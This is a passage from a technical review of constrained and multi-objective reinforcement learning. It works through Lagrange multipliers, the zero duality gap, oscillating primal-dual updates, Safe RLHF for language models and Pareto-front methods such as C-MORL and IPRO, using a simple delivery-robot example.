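MORL-FB is ahead on most tasks despite having less data. On Walker, however, PD-MORL has a much larger hypervolume and does at least as well for more than half of the preferences, although MORL-FB's average utility is slightly higher.

The method is also sensitive to the length of z. On Hopper, average utility was 2,360 with a length of 150 and 2,010 with a length of 300, and the lower figure would put the method behind PD-MORL. The published settings list a length of 300, but the Hopper result in the table matches the figure for 150.

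The advantage of the reward-free design is clearest when the agent trains on few preferences. Chen and colleagues repeated some of the experiments using only the preferences that weight a single objective and the one that weights all objectives equally. MORL-FB lost little performance, while PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve, another weight-conditioned method, became noticeably worse. A version of MORL-FB trained on two objectives for Hopper also performed well, without retraining, when jump height and vertical speed were added to the reward as new objectives. Chen and colleagues expect more difficulty in environments where rewards are rare, since the method has no special way of exploring them.

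It is unclear whether the hypernetwork or the reward-free method is better, because Chen and colleagues did not use the hypernetwork as a baseline and the two groups measured hypervolume from different reference points.

Chen and colleagues justify using weighted sums by citing Lu and colleagues' result that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front. That result depends on randomised policies, whereas MORL-FB trains its policy to take the action with the highest estimated value. Among deterministic policies, preference weights still lead only to the supported ones. The forward-backward representation is less restricted, because it works with any reward that adds up over the steps of a run. An engineer could obtain the robot's Middle route by writing a reward given only for taking that route, but would need to know beforehand that they wanted Middle.

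## What a Lagrange multiplier does when costs are limited

Instead of trading hazards off against deliveries, the robot's operator may want to limit them: earn as much delivery reward as possible while keeping the average hazard cost at or below 5. Researchers model such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent has one reward to maximise and one or more costs, each with a budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

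$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every cost } i$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $J_{c_i}$ the expected discounted sum of cost i, and $d_i$ its budget.

Costs are now positive numbers: 8 for Fast, 5 for Middle and 0 for Slow. A budget of 5 rules out always taking Fast, so Middle is the best single route, with a delivery reward of 5. The robot can do better by taking Fast with probability 5/8 and Slow otherwise, which gives an average cost of 5/8 × 8 = 5 and an average reward of 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2 = 7.

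When the model is known and small, a linear programme finds such policies. Its variables are the discounted action frequencies from the section on weighted sums. For the robot, the variables are just the probabilities of the three routes:

$$\max\; 10p_F + 5p_M + 2p_S \quad\text{subject to}\quad 8p_F + 5p_M \le 5,\quad p_F + p_M + p_S = 1,\quad p \ge 0$$

A linear programme with two such constraints has an optimal solution with at most two non-zero variables, which here are Fast and Slow. Altman showed that a finite problem always has an optimal stationary policy, though that policy may have to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomising with having several constraints, but the robot needs to randomise with only one.

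The budget applies to the average cost per trip, and five trips in eight still cost 8. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) studies limits that hold on every run, which a later section covers.

### The multiplier as a price

A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit into a price. The Lagrangian charges $\lambda_i$ for each unit of cost i above its budget and pays the same amount for each unit below it:

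$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\right), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The robot has a single multiplier, again called k. Fast is 3 units over budget, so it scores 10 − 3k. Middle uses exactly its budget and scores 5. Slow leaves 5 units unused and scores 2 + 5k.

| k | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
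| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

For every k, the best score is an upper bound on what the robot can earn within its budget. This is because a policy within the budget has a charge of zero or less, so its score is at least its delivery reward. The dual problem is to find the k with the lowest upper bound. As k rises, Fast's score falls and Slow's score rises, until both equal 7 at k = 1. No policy within the budget can therefore earn more than 7, and the mixture is optimal because it earns exactly 7.

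The multiplier also measures how much reward a larger budget adds. With a budget of 6, the robot could take Fast on three quarters of its trips and earn 8, so one more unit of permitted hazard adds one unit of reward. This rate is the multiplier, k = 1, and it holds for all budgets between 0 and 8. Above 8, the robot can always take Fast, so a larger budget adds no reward and the best multiplier is 0.

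These scores are the earlier weighted sums, such as 10 − 8k for Fast, with 5k added to each, so the same route wins at the same k. With a constraint, somebody chooses the budget and the algorithm looks for k, whereas with a weighted sum somebody chooses k and accepts the resulting hazard cost.

### The zero duality gap

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best reward a policy can earn within the budget. For the robot, it is 7 − 7 = 0. If the robot had to use a single route every time, the gap would be 7 − 5 = 2, and no value of k would make Middle the best choice.

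*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is always zero if policies may randomise freely, rewards and costs are bounded, and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The Slow route meets Slater's condition here, because its cost of 0 is below the limit of 5. The result is not obvious, because the expected return is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities, and in non-concave problems the dual usually gives only an upper bound.

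The proof treats the best attainable reward as a function of the budget. By a known theorem, there is no gap if Slater's condition holds and this function is concave. To show that it is concave, Paternain and colleagues take the best policies for two different budgets and average their discounted frequencies. As an earlier section explained, some policy has these averaged frequencies. It earns the average of the two rewards at the average of the two costs, so the best reward for the middle budget is at least that high. For the robot, the best reward is 2 + b for a budget b of up to 8, and 10 beyond that, which is concave. If the robot can use only single routes, the function is not concave, because the best reward jumps from 2 to 5 at a budget of 5 and from 5 to 10 at a budget of 8.

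A neural network can represent only some policies, which may bring back a gap. Suppose that the network can match the action probabilities of any policy with a total error of at most ε in each state. The dual value can then fall below the true optimum by at most

$$\left(B_0 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\right)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ bounds the main reward, B bounds the constrained ones, and λ contains the multipliers of a slightly stricter problem. If both bounds are 1, the multipliers add up to 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 2, out of a possible return of 100. But Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in common use often don't meet this assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network may be unable to split its choice between two very different actions, as the robot's best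 policy does.

A grid-world experiment illustrates the theory. The short way to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, a detour crosses a safe one, and the agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When the policy took only one small learning step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap was wider when the policy had to treat larger blocks of neighbouring cells alike. In every case but the coarsest, where learning failed, always taking the safe bridge was close to optimal, so the experiment does not test problems that need a substantial mixture.

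### Why the right price does not determine the policy

As with the earlier weighted sums, Fast, Slow and all their mixtures tie at k = 1. An agent that maximises its score with the right multiplier may therefore choose Fast, which exceeds the budget, or Slow, which earns 2 instead of 7. To find the optimal mixture, the agent also needs to check that its average cost equals the budget.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), who had proved the zero gap two years earlier, prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, but that other policies may too. In their example, an agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and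 otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

The Lagrangian gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step in a region. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, it stays in R1 forever. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only at the best multipliers, $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$. Every step then earns the same reward, so all policies are optimal and the multipliers cannot be used to choose between them.

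Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the Lagrangian creates a problem of this kind. If the constrained problem needs randomisation, its random solution must tie with that deterministic policy. They conclude that constrained learning can solve problems that learning with fixed weights cannot. This is correct in the sense that no weights single out the right policy, although it is still among the tied optimal policies. An agent with memory could also avoid randomising by spending two steps in R1, one at the base, two in R2 and one at the base again.

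### Learning the price

In practice nobody knows the best multiplier beforehand, so the agent learns it together with the policy. The usual loop improves the policy for the current multiplier, measures its cost, and then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - \text{budget})\right)$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the cost limit and falls when the agent stays below it. Methods that adjust the multiplier this way are called primal-dual because they update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

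Suppose the robot starts with k = 0 and a step size η of 0.08, and always takes the best route for the current k. Each round with Fast raises k by 0.08 × 3 = 0.24, and each round with Slow lowers it by 0.08 × 5 = 0.40. After three rounds of Fast, k is 0.72, and the sequence continues as follows:

| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
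| Route | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow |

In round 12, k is 0.72 again and the cycle repeats. Over the eight rounds, the robot takes Fast five times and Slow three times, so its average cost is 5 and its average reward is 7, the same as in the optimal mixture. But whenever training stops, the latest policy is either Fast or Slow. With a smaller step size of η = 0.008, k eventually stays between 0.96 and 1.024, but the robot still switches routes.

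Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the agent keeps updating the multipliers while it acts, its long-run average costs meet the budgets and its long-run average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible distance from a budget in one step. For the robot, this bound is 0.08 × 25/2 = 1.

The proposed solution is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The agent learns one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and during use it updates the multiplier from the costs it incurs. The multiplier therefore tracks how far past costs have exceeded the limit. The robot would switch to Slow after a run of high-cost trips and back to Fast once it had made up for them. Drawing at random from all the policies seen during training would also give the right averages, but it would require storing thousands of neural networks,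 which is impractical.

The method was tested on an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps each, every run met all four requirements. The task had no other reward to maximise, so it does not test how much reward the method gives up to meet them.

### Damping the swings

Training a neural network makes the problem worse, because the policy cannot switch immediately. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the monitoring task, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during that delay, which made the next swing larger.

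*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation with control theory. The usual multiplier update adds up all past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. This sum keeps growing until the cost falls back to the limit, so the multiplier is highest just when the agent no longer needs to reduce its cost.

If the robot gradually changes its probability p of taking Fast, it raises p while the multiplier k is below 1 and lowers p while k is above 1. The multiplier rises while p is above 5/8 and falls while p is below 5/8, so the pair (p, k) circles around the solution (5/8, 1). In the general analysis by Stooke and colleagues, the curvature of the reward and cost can damp this motion, but the robot's average reward and cost are linear in p, so there is no damping.

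Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral. With $e_t$ for the excess cost in round t, the multiplier is, in outline,

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; K_I\sum_{j\le t} e_j + K_P\, e_t + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose the accumulated multiplier is 0.6 and the cost has just risen from 5 to 6. With $K_I = 0.08$, the integral term alone gives a multiplier of 0.68. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are both 0.2, the other two terms add 0.4, so the multiplier reaches 1.08 immediately. The proportional term responds to the present excess, and the derivative term responds to its direction of change. For the gradually changing robot, the proportional term alone turns the circle into an inward spiral that ends at p = 5/8. This works only if the policy can represent the mixture and moves towards it in small steps.

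In one comparison, Stooke and colleagues used DoggoButton1, a task from the Safety Gym benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, with a cost limit of 200. With the traditional update, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit. They report the best results at the time across Safety Gym. They also point out that earlier convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which can allow many violations before the multiplier takes full effect.

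Researchers were still working on the multiplier's instability in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and compensates for them, and treats both PID control and the traditional update as special cases. It was tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with one multiplier. The paper studies networks that predict a separate multiplier for each state, which is harder still to learn because the network may set the multiplier too high for safe states near a hazard, or stop predicting the right value for a hazard that the agent no longer visits. A textbook from August, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also presents oscillation as a serious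 drawback of an otherwise simple method.

### Prices that grow too large or change too fast

If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier k never stops rising. For example, if Slow had a cost of 1 and the operator set a budget of 0, k would grow by 0.08 every round, even on the safest route. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this case by requiring a simulated agent never to touch the ground, which is impossible. The multiplier grew without limit, the error of the network that estimates values diverged, and performance collapsed.

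Normalising the multipliers prevented this. This rescales the weights on the main reward and the constraints to add up to 1. With one constraint, the reward gets a weight of 1/(1 + k) and the cost a weight of k/(1 + k). At k = 1,000, the penalised reward for a trip on Fast is 10 − 8,000 = −7,990 without normalisation and about −8 with it. The ranking of the routes stays the same, but the network has to learn much smaller numbers. Normalisation cannot make an impossible constraint possible, and the agent may still abandon its task. In another experiment, with several constraints that could be met, the agent learned a trivial behaviour that satisfied them all but did not complete the task. Adding a minimum success rate as another constraint solved this.

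A changing price causes a different difficulty in deep Q-learning. If the network learns the value of reward minus λ times cost, a large change in λ makes all its outputs wrong, and relearning them is slow. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, discuss an alternative from 2022 that learns the reward value Q and the cost value K separately and applies the multiplier only when choosing an action:

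$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\; Q(s,a') - \lambda K(s,a')$$

This is the vector-valued Q-function of the previous section with a learned weight, so a new weight can change the agent's choice before any retraining. Girstl and colleagues also separate the predicted future states from the rewards and costs, so that the agent can adapt quickly when hazards move. In a small grid world with a cost budget of 5 and ten runs per method, they report that their agent performed comparably to established methods and adapted within a few interactions with the environment.

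They also write that the zero duality gap guarantees convergence to the optimal policy. The robot is a counterexample, because an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action never settles on the 5/8 mixture, even with perfect values and unlimited data.

### Training language models with a multiplier

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a second model that scores harm, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the expected harm.

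An oscillating multiplier is a practical problem because developers deploy the final model, not an average over training. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address this with updates that anticipate the next step. Two other approaches avoid updating the model and multiplier together. One retrains the model almost to completion for each multiplier value, which takes a lot of computation. The other calculates the multiplier in advance from a formula for the ideal policy, but a neural network may be unable to match that policy.

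For fixed multipliers, the formula is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $S_\lambda$ the score of response y to prompt x with the price included, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty removes ties, as the entropy term of Lu and colleagues did, so each multiplier has exactly one best policy.

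However, that policy can be very sensitive to the multiplier. In a small example from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between a useful but risky response and a safe one. The risky response earns 1 more in reward, and the original model gives it 30 per cent of the time, which is also the most the limit allows. With β = 0.05, the right multiplier is 1. By the formula, a multiplier of 0.9 would raise the share of risky responses to 76 per cent, and one of 1.1 would lower it to about 5 per cent. When Li and colleagues tested both methods on this example, the ordinary primal-dual updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic updates converged.

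When the robot changes p gradually, with p and k taking simultaneous steps of size 0.01 along their gradients, each step slightly overshoots the circle around (5/8, 1). Their distance from the solution doubles about every 217 steps until p or k reaches a limit. The optimistic method replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which is what the next gradient would be if it changed by the same amount again. With the same step size, the distance then halves about every 215 steps.

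Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the final policy and multipliers converge at a geometric rate. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and an original model that gives every allowed response some probability. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a region around the best policy that the network can represent, and the region's size depends on the errors in each update.

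Their main experiment trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 27,000 prompts, with 3,000 more for testing. They used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and chose large step sizes, including 0.5 for the multiplier, to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. Under these conditions, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary one on both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that the method tolerates poorly chosen step sizes, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned ordinary method. The scores also come from learned reward and cost models, so they may not match people's judgments of the responses.

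## Whether multi-objective learning needs a Lagrange multiplier

*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reviews constrained Markov decision processes and multi-objective learning, then states that its own method, by contrast, "does not require specifying a Lagrange multiplier or similar hyperparameter". (A hyperparameter is a setting that an engineer chooses before training.) This statement is easy to misread as saying that multi-objective learning needs no multiplier. The paper's method treats reaching a goal and avoiding a hazard as hard constraints, as the next section explains.

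So the claim is only about their method. If anything, the passage suggests that multi-objective learning does need a multiplier or something like it. That is consistent with some of the multi-objective work they cite, such as the networks of Mossalam, Abels and Yang and their colleagues, which all use weights, but not with Pareto Q-learning, also cited, which compares vectors by dominance alone.

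Multi-objective learning arguably doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier. Pareto dominance compares policies on each objective separately, so it requires no exchange rate between objectives. An algorithm that returns the whole Pareto front therefore doesn't have to fix a rate before training. A user with a budget can then rule out the policies that exceed it and choose the best of the rest.

The point about dominance is correct. If the robot's operator measures hazards in units a hundred times smaller, Fast becomes (10, −800) and Slow stays at (2, 0). Neither dominates the other, just as before, although the multiplier at which they tie changes from 1 to 0.01. But dominance alone doesn't choose between Fast and Slow, and the other two steps of the argument hold only under certain conditions.

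### Weights as multipliers

Some algorithms, including Pareto Q-learning, can find a Pareto front without an exchange rate between objectives. Pareto Conditioned Networks also do without one, taking a desired return as input instead of a weight. Algorithms based on weighted sums use an exchange rate in every update. For the robot, this rate is k, the ratio of the hazard weight to the delivery weight, and it ranks the routes just as a Lagrange multiplier of k does. Weights of one half each therefore give k = 1, the robot's multiplier for budgets between 0 and 8.

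Every weighted sum with a positive weight on reward also solves some constrained problem. Suppose π has the highest score for a given k, and the operator sets the budget equal to π's own hazard cost. With D for delivery reward and H for hazard cost, any other policy π′ within this budget satisfies

$$D(\pi') \;\le\; D(\pi) - k\left(H(\pi) - H(\pi')\right) \;\le\; D(\pi)$$

The left inequality holds because π has the best score, and the right one because π′ costs no more than π. So π earns the most of any policy within the budget, and k is a multiplier for that budget.

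The safer version of Middle, worth (5, −2), is best for every k between 5/6 and 3/2. It is also the best policy for a budget of 2, even if the robot may randomise. The ends of the range of k are the rates at which the best achievable delivery reward changes with the budget. One more unit of budget would add 5/6 of a unit of reward, because the robot could sometimes take Fast, and one unit less would reduce the reward by 3/2, because the robot would sometimes have to take Slow.

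Envelope Q-learning trains on many weights at once, so nobody has to choose a multiplier beforehand, but the multipliers are still there.

This equivalence holds only for supported policies. The original Middle policy, with value (5, −5), is not best for any weights, so it has no multiplier. An algorithm needs something other than a fixed multiplier to find it.

### Learning the weights from a budget

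*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) uses the link between weights and multipliers to solve constrained problems with multi-objective methods. Its framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives and learns which preference over them makes the policy meet its constraints.

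The framework leaves open the choice of how to update the preference and the choice of how to improve the policy for a given preference. Lagrangian relaxation, the method of the previous section, is one way to make both choices. Its policy step maximises a weighted sum, and its preference step raises the weight on a cost that exceeds its budget and lowers it otherwise. In the robot's eight-round cycle, k rose from 0.72 to 1.20 before the robot first took Slow. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the weight on hazards rose from 0.42 to 0.55. The robot changes route when this weight passes 0.5.

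Other combinations give new algorithms, and Huang and colleagues report that these perform better. One learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for cases where the exact limit is not known in advance.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) write in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that adjusting preferences to keep costs below their limits "exactly aligns with the Lagrangian method". They say it also has the same weakness, since the policy and the preferences keep disturbing each other during training. This is right for weighted sums. But the version of LP3 that they tested applies preferences to the agent's action probabilities instead of its rewards, so its preference is not literally a penalty per unit of cost, as a Lagrange multiplier is. The training is still unstable because the preference has to be learned alongside the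 policy.

### Reading a policy off the front

LP3 searches for a constrained solution among preferences over reward and cost. This makes sense because a policy with the highest reward within a budget is normally Pareto-optimal when the costs count as objectives. Any policy that dominated it would also be within the budget, so it could not have a higher reward. It could only have the same reward at a lower cost.

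A policy that is optimal for a given budget can therefore be off the Pareto front only if another policy earns the same reward at a lower cost. If one route earns a reward of 5 at a cost of 5 and another earns 5 at a cost of 4, both are optimal for a budget of 5, but only the second is on the front. An operator can choose from the front without giving up any reward.

However, the front has to be complete. Suppose the budget is 5 and only fixed routes are allowed. An operator who has all three routes picks Middle and earns 5, while one who has only the convex coverage set, Fast and Slow, has to pick Slow and earns 2. If the robot may randomise, the front must also include the mixtures of Fast and Slow, one of which earns 7.

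The Pareto front must also include the costs. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) consider several rewards with separate safety limits. They call a safe policy safe Pareto-optimal if no other safe policy dominates it on the rewards alone. They point out that removing unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not generally produce the set of safe Pareto-optimal policies.

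Suppose there are two rewards, one cost and a budget of 3, and the agent must choose one of three policies:

| Policy | Rewards | Cost | On the front for rewards only | On the front with cost as an objective | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | (5, 5) | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careful | (4, 4) | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Idle | (3, 3) | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

On rewards alone, Risky dominates Careful and Idle, so it is the only policy on the Pareto front. Risky exceeds the budget, so filtering the front by the budget leaves nothing, even though Careful is a good answer. When cost is a third objective, all three policies are on the front, and the budget removes only Risky. Idle remains because it has the lowest cost, so Careful and Idle must be compared again on rewards alone, which leaves Careful.

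The two results are therefore compatible. An operator can read the answer off a front that includes every cost, by applying the budget and then deleting whatever is dominated on rewards. A front for rewards alone may have discarded the answer before the operator sees it. (If the agent may randomise, taking Risky a quarter of the time and Careful otherwise earns (4.25, 4.25) at a cost of exactly 3. This beats Careful, and the front for rewards alone misses it too.)

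Adding costs as objectives makes the front larger but does not make learning safe. Li and colleagues object that when safety is just another objective, a policy's safety depends on the chosen preference. This objection applies to a user who picks weights without checking the resulting cost. It applies less to a user who checks each policy's cost and rejects policies over budget, provided the cost estimates are accurate. But the agent must still try Risky, or something like it, to learn its cost.

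Li and colleagues avoid this by imposing the limits from the start. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards, which encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of costs. With high probability, every policy it uses during training meets the limits. The limits apply to expected cost, either over a whole run or at a single time step, so individual runs can still exceed them.

To choose among safe policies, they use the smooth Tchebycheff score, with the ideal point set to the best value that safe policies can reach for each objective. In the example, if any of the three policies can be chosen but randomising is not allowed, that point is (4, 4) instead of (5, 5). They prove that if policies may randomise, varying the positive weights in this score gives exactly the safe Pareto-optimal policies.

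The gap between the returned policy's score and the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training runs. This is the same rate as for the unconstrained algorithms of Qiu and colleagues. A second version, as in that work, explores only once, without using a preference. Both versions need a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare, along with its costs. If neither is known, the agent must learn them first, and the total violation during training is bounded by a constant instead of being zero. The limits must also be known before training, so the approach does not suit an operator who wants to see the Pareto front before setting them.

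### Filling gaps with constrained problems

An algorithm can also build a front by solving a series of constrained problems. Each time, it maximises one objective while requiring the others to reach certain thresholds, and then it changes the thresholds. With fixed routes, hazard limits of 8, 5 and 0 produce Fast, Middle and Slow respectively. Unlike a weighted sum, this method finds Middle, as long as the algorithm solves each problem exactly. The traditional version fixes a grid of thresholds in advance, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

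*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents C-MORL, which avoids the grid by working in two stages. It first trains a few policies on weighted sums with fixed weights. With two objectives, the weights might be six evenly spaced pairs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For the robot, the three pairs that favour delivery would produce Fast and the other three would produce Slow.

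The second stage looks for gaps. It selects the policies whose neighbours on the front are furthest away, and improves each of them on one objective at a time while limiting the losses on the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; G_l^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad G_i^{\pi} \ge \beta\, G_i^{\pi_r} \;\text{ for every } i \ne l$$

Here $G_i^{\pi}$ is the expected return of π on objective i, $\pi_r$ is the policy from the previous step, and β is a fraction such as 0.9. Suppose the robot starts from Slow, with β = 0.9 and safety measured as 10 minus the hazard cost. The first step lets this safety margin fall from 10 to 9, which allows a mixture with a hazard cost of 1 and a delivery reward of 3. The next step allows a margin of 8.1 and a delivery reward of 3.9, so the policies move along the line from Slow towards Fast. The rule assumes positive returns. If it were applied to Fast's hazard return of −8,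 it would require a return of at least −7.2, forcing an improvement instead of permitting a loss.

Liu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers in their theory, where they rely on the zero duality gap, but not in their main algorithm. Instead they add a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; G_l^{\pi} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ne l}\log\left(G_i^{\pi} - \beta\, G_i^{\pi_r}\right)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a return approaches its threshold, which keeps the policy on the permitted side. A larger t makes the barrier have less effect until the return is very close to the threshold.

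A multiplier is still implicit in this formula. In the gradient, objective i has a weight of 1/(t × slack), where the slack is the distance from the threshold. For the robot with a hazard budget of 5 and t = 10, the best policy takes Fast with probability 0.6125 and has a hazard cost of 4.9. The slack is therefore 0.1, and the weight is 1/(10 × 0.1) = 1, the same as the Lagrange multiplier. The delivery reward is 6.9 instead of 7, a loss of 0.1, which equals the proven limit of (n − 1)/t for n objectives.

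The current slack determines this weight, so nobody has to set it or learn it in a separate loop. The barrier also removes the tie between Fast and Slow, so a policy that can represent the mixture has a single best solution. An engineer still has to choose β and t, but not how much delivery reward a unit of hazard is worth.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks with up to nine objectives. It had the highest average hypervolume on all ten and the highest expected utility on nine. The table shows hypervolumes for six of them, in units that differ between rows:

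| Task | Objectives | C-MORL | Best other method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 10% |
| Hopper | 3 | 2.29 | 1.94 | 18% |
| Ant | 2 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 1% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4% |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.93 | 7.28 | 9% |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 3.67 | 3.66 | below 1% |

The leads on Ant and the fruit tree are much smaller than the standard deviations, so they count as ties. Liu and colleagues report a hypervolume advantage of up to 35 per cent over the best earlier methods. That figure matches C-MORL's lead over one baseline on the three-objective Hopper, but its lead over a stronger baseline there is 18 per cent.

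The choice of β made little difference on the two-objective Ant task. Values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave hypervolumes of 3.05, 3.07 and 3.08, with standard deviations of about 0.25. This suggests that using β does not just replace one sensitive setting with another, although the evidence comes from a single task.

### Searching the front region by region

*Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation*, or IPRO, uses constrained problems to search the space of value vectors systematically. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, begin by finding the best and worst value on each objective, which gives a box that must contain the whole front. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

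1. Pick a point in the unexplored part of the box, called the referent.
2. Look for a Pareto-optimal policy that is better than the referent on every objective.
3. If there is one, add it to the front. Discard all points that it dominates, and all points better than it on every objective, since no policy can reach those.
4. If there is none, discard all points that are better than the referent on every objective.
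5. Stop when no undiscovered policy can be further than a chosen tolerance from one already found.

For the robot's fixed routes, the box runs from (2, −8) to (10, 0), and the algorithm starts with Fast and Slow. An undiscovered policy could be up to 8 units away from both. With (2, −8) as the referent, the search finds Middle, which reduces this maximum to 3. Two more searches, from (5, −8) and (2, −5), find no other policies, so the front is complete.

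The search in step 2 can be written as a constrained problem, which is to maximise the sum of all rewards while keeping each objective above the referent by at least the tolerance. Röpke and colleagues prove that this works for any class of policies. Solving it with a primal-dual method again requires Lagrange multipliers, one for each objective. For a small known model with randomised policies, a linear programme solves it without a learned multiplier.

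In their experiments, though, they did neither. They wanted deterministic policies with memory, for which the search is computationally hard, so they trained neural networks to maximise a variant of the Chebyshev score:

$$s_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{V}) = \min_i\; \lambda_i\,(V_i - r_i) + \rho\sum_i \lambda_i\,(V_i - r_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the referent, and a small positive ρ breaks ties in favour of policies that are not dominated. Each $\lambda_i$ is 1 divided by the range of objective i, which puts all objectives on the same scale, and is not a Lagrange multiplier. Middle is 3 units better than the referent (2, −8) on both objectives, while Fast and Slow are each no better than it on one objective, so Middle has the highest score when ρ is small.

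They tested three versions with different learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and deep Q-learning), with five runs per task. The baselines were Pareto Conditioned Networks and two weighted-sum methods: envelope Q-learning and GPI-LS, which chooses its own training weights. The table shows the remaining distance to the furthest undiscovered policy, so lower is better. They used the best policies found by any method as the true front.

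| Method | Deep sea treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

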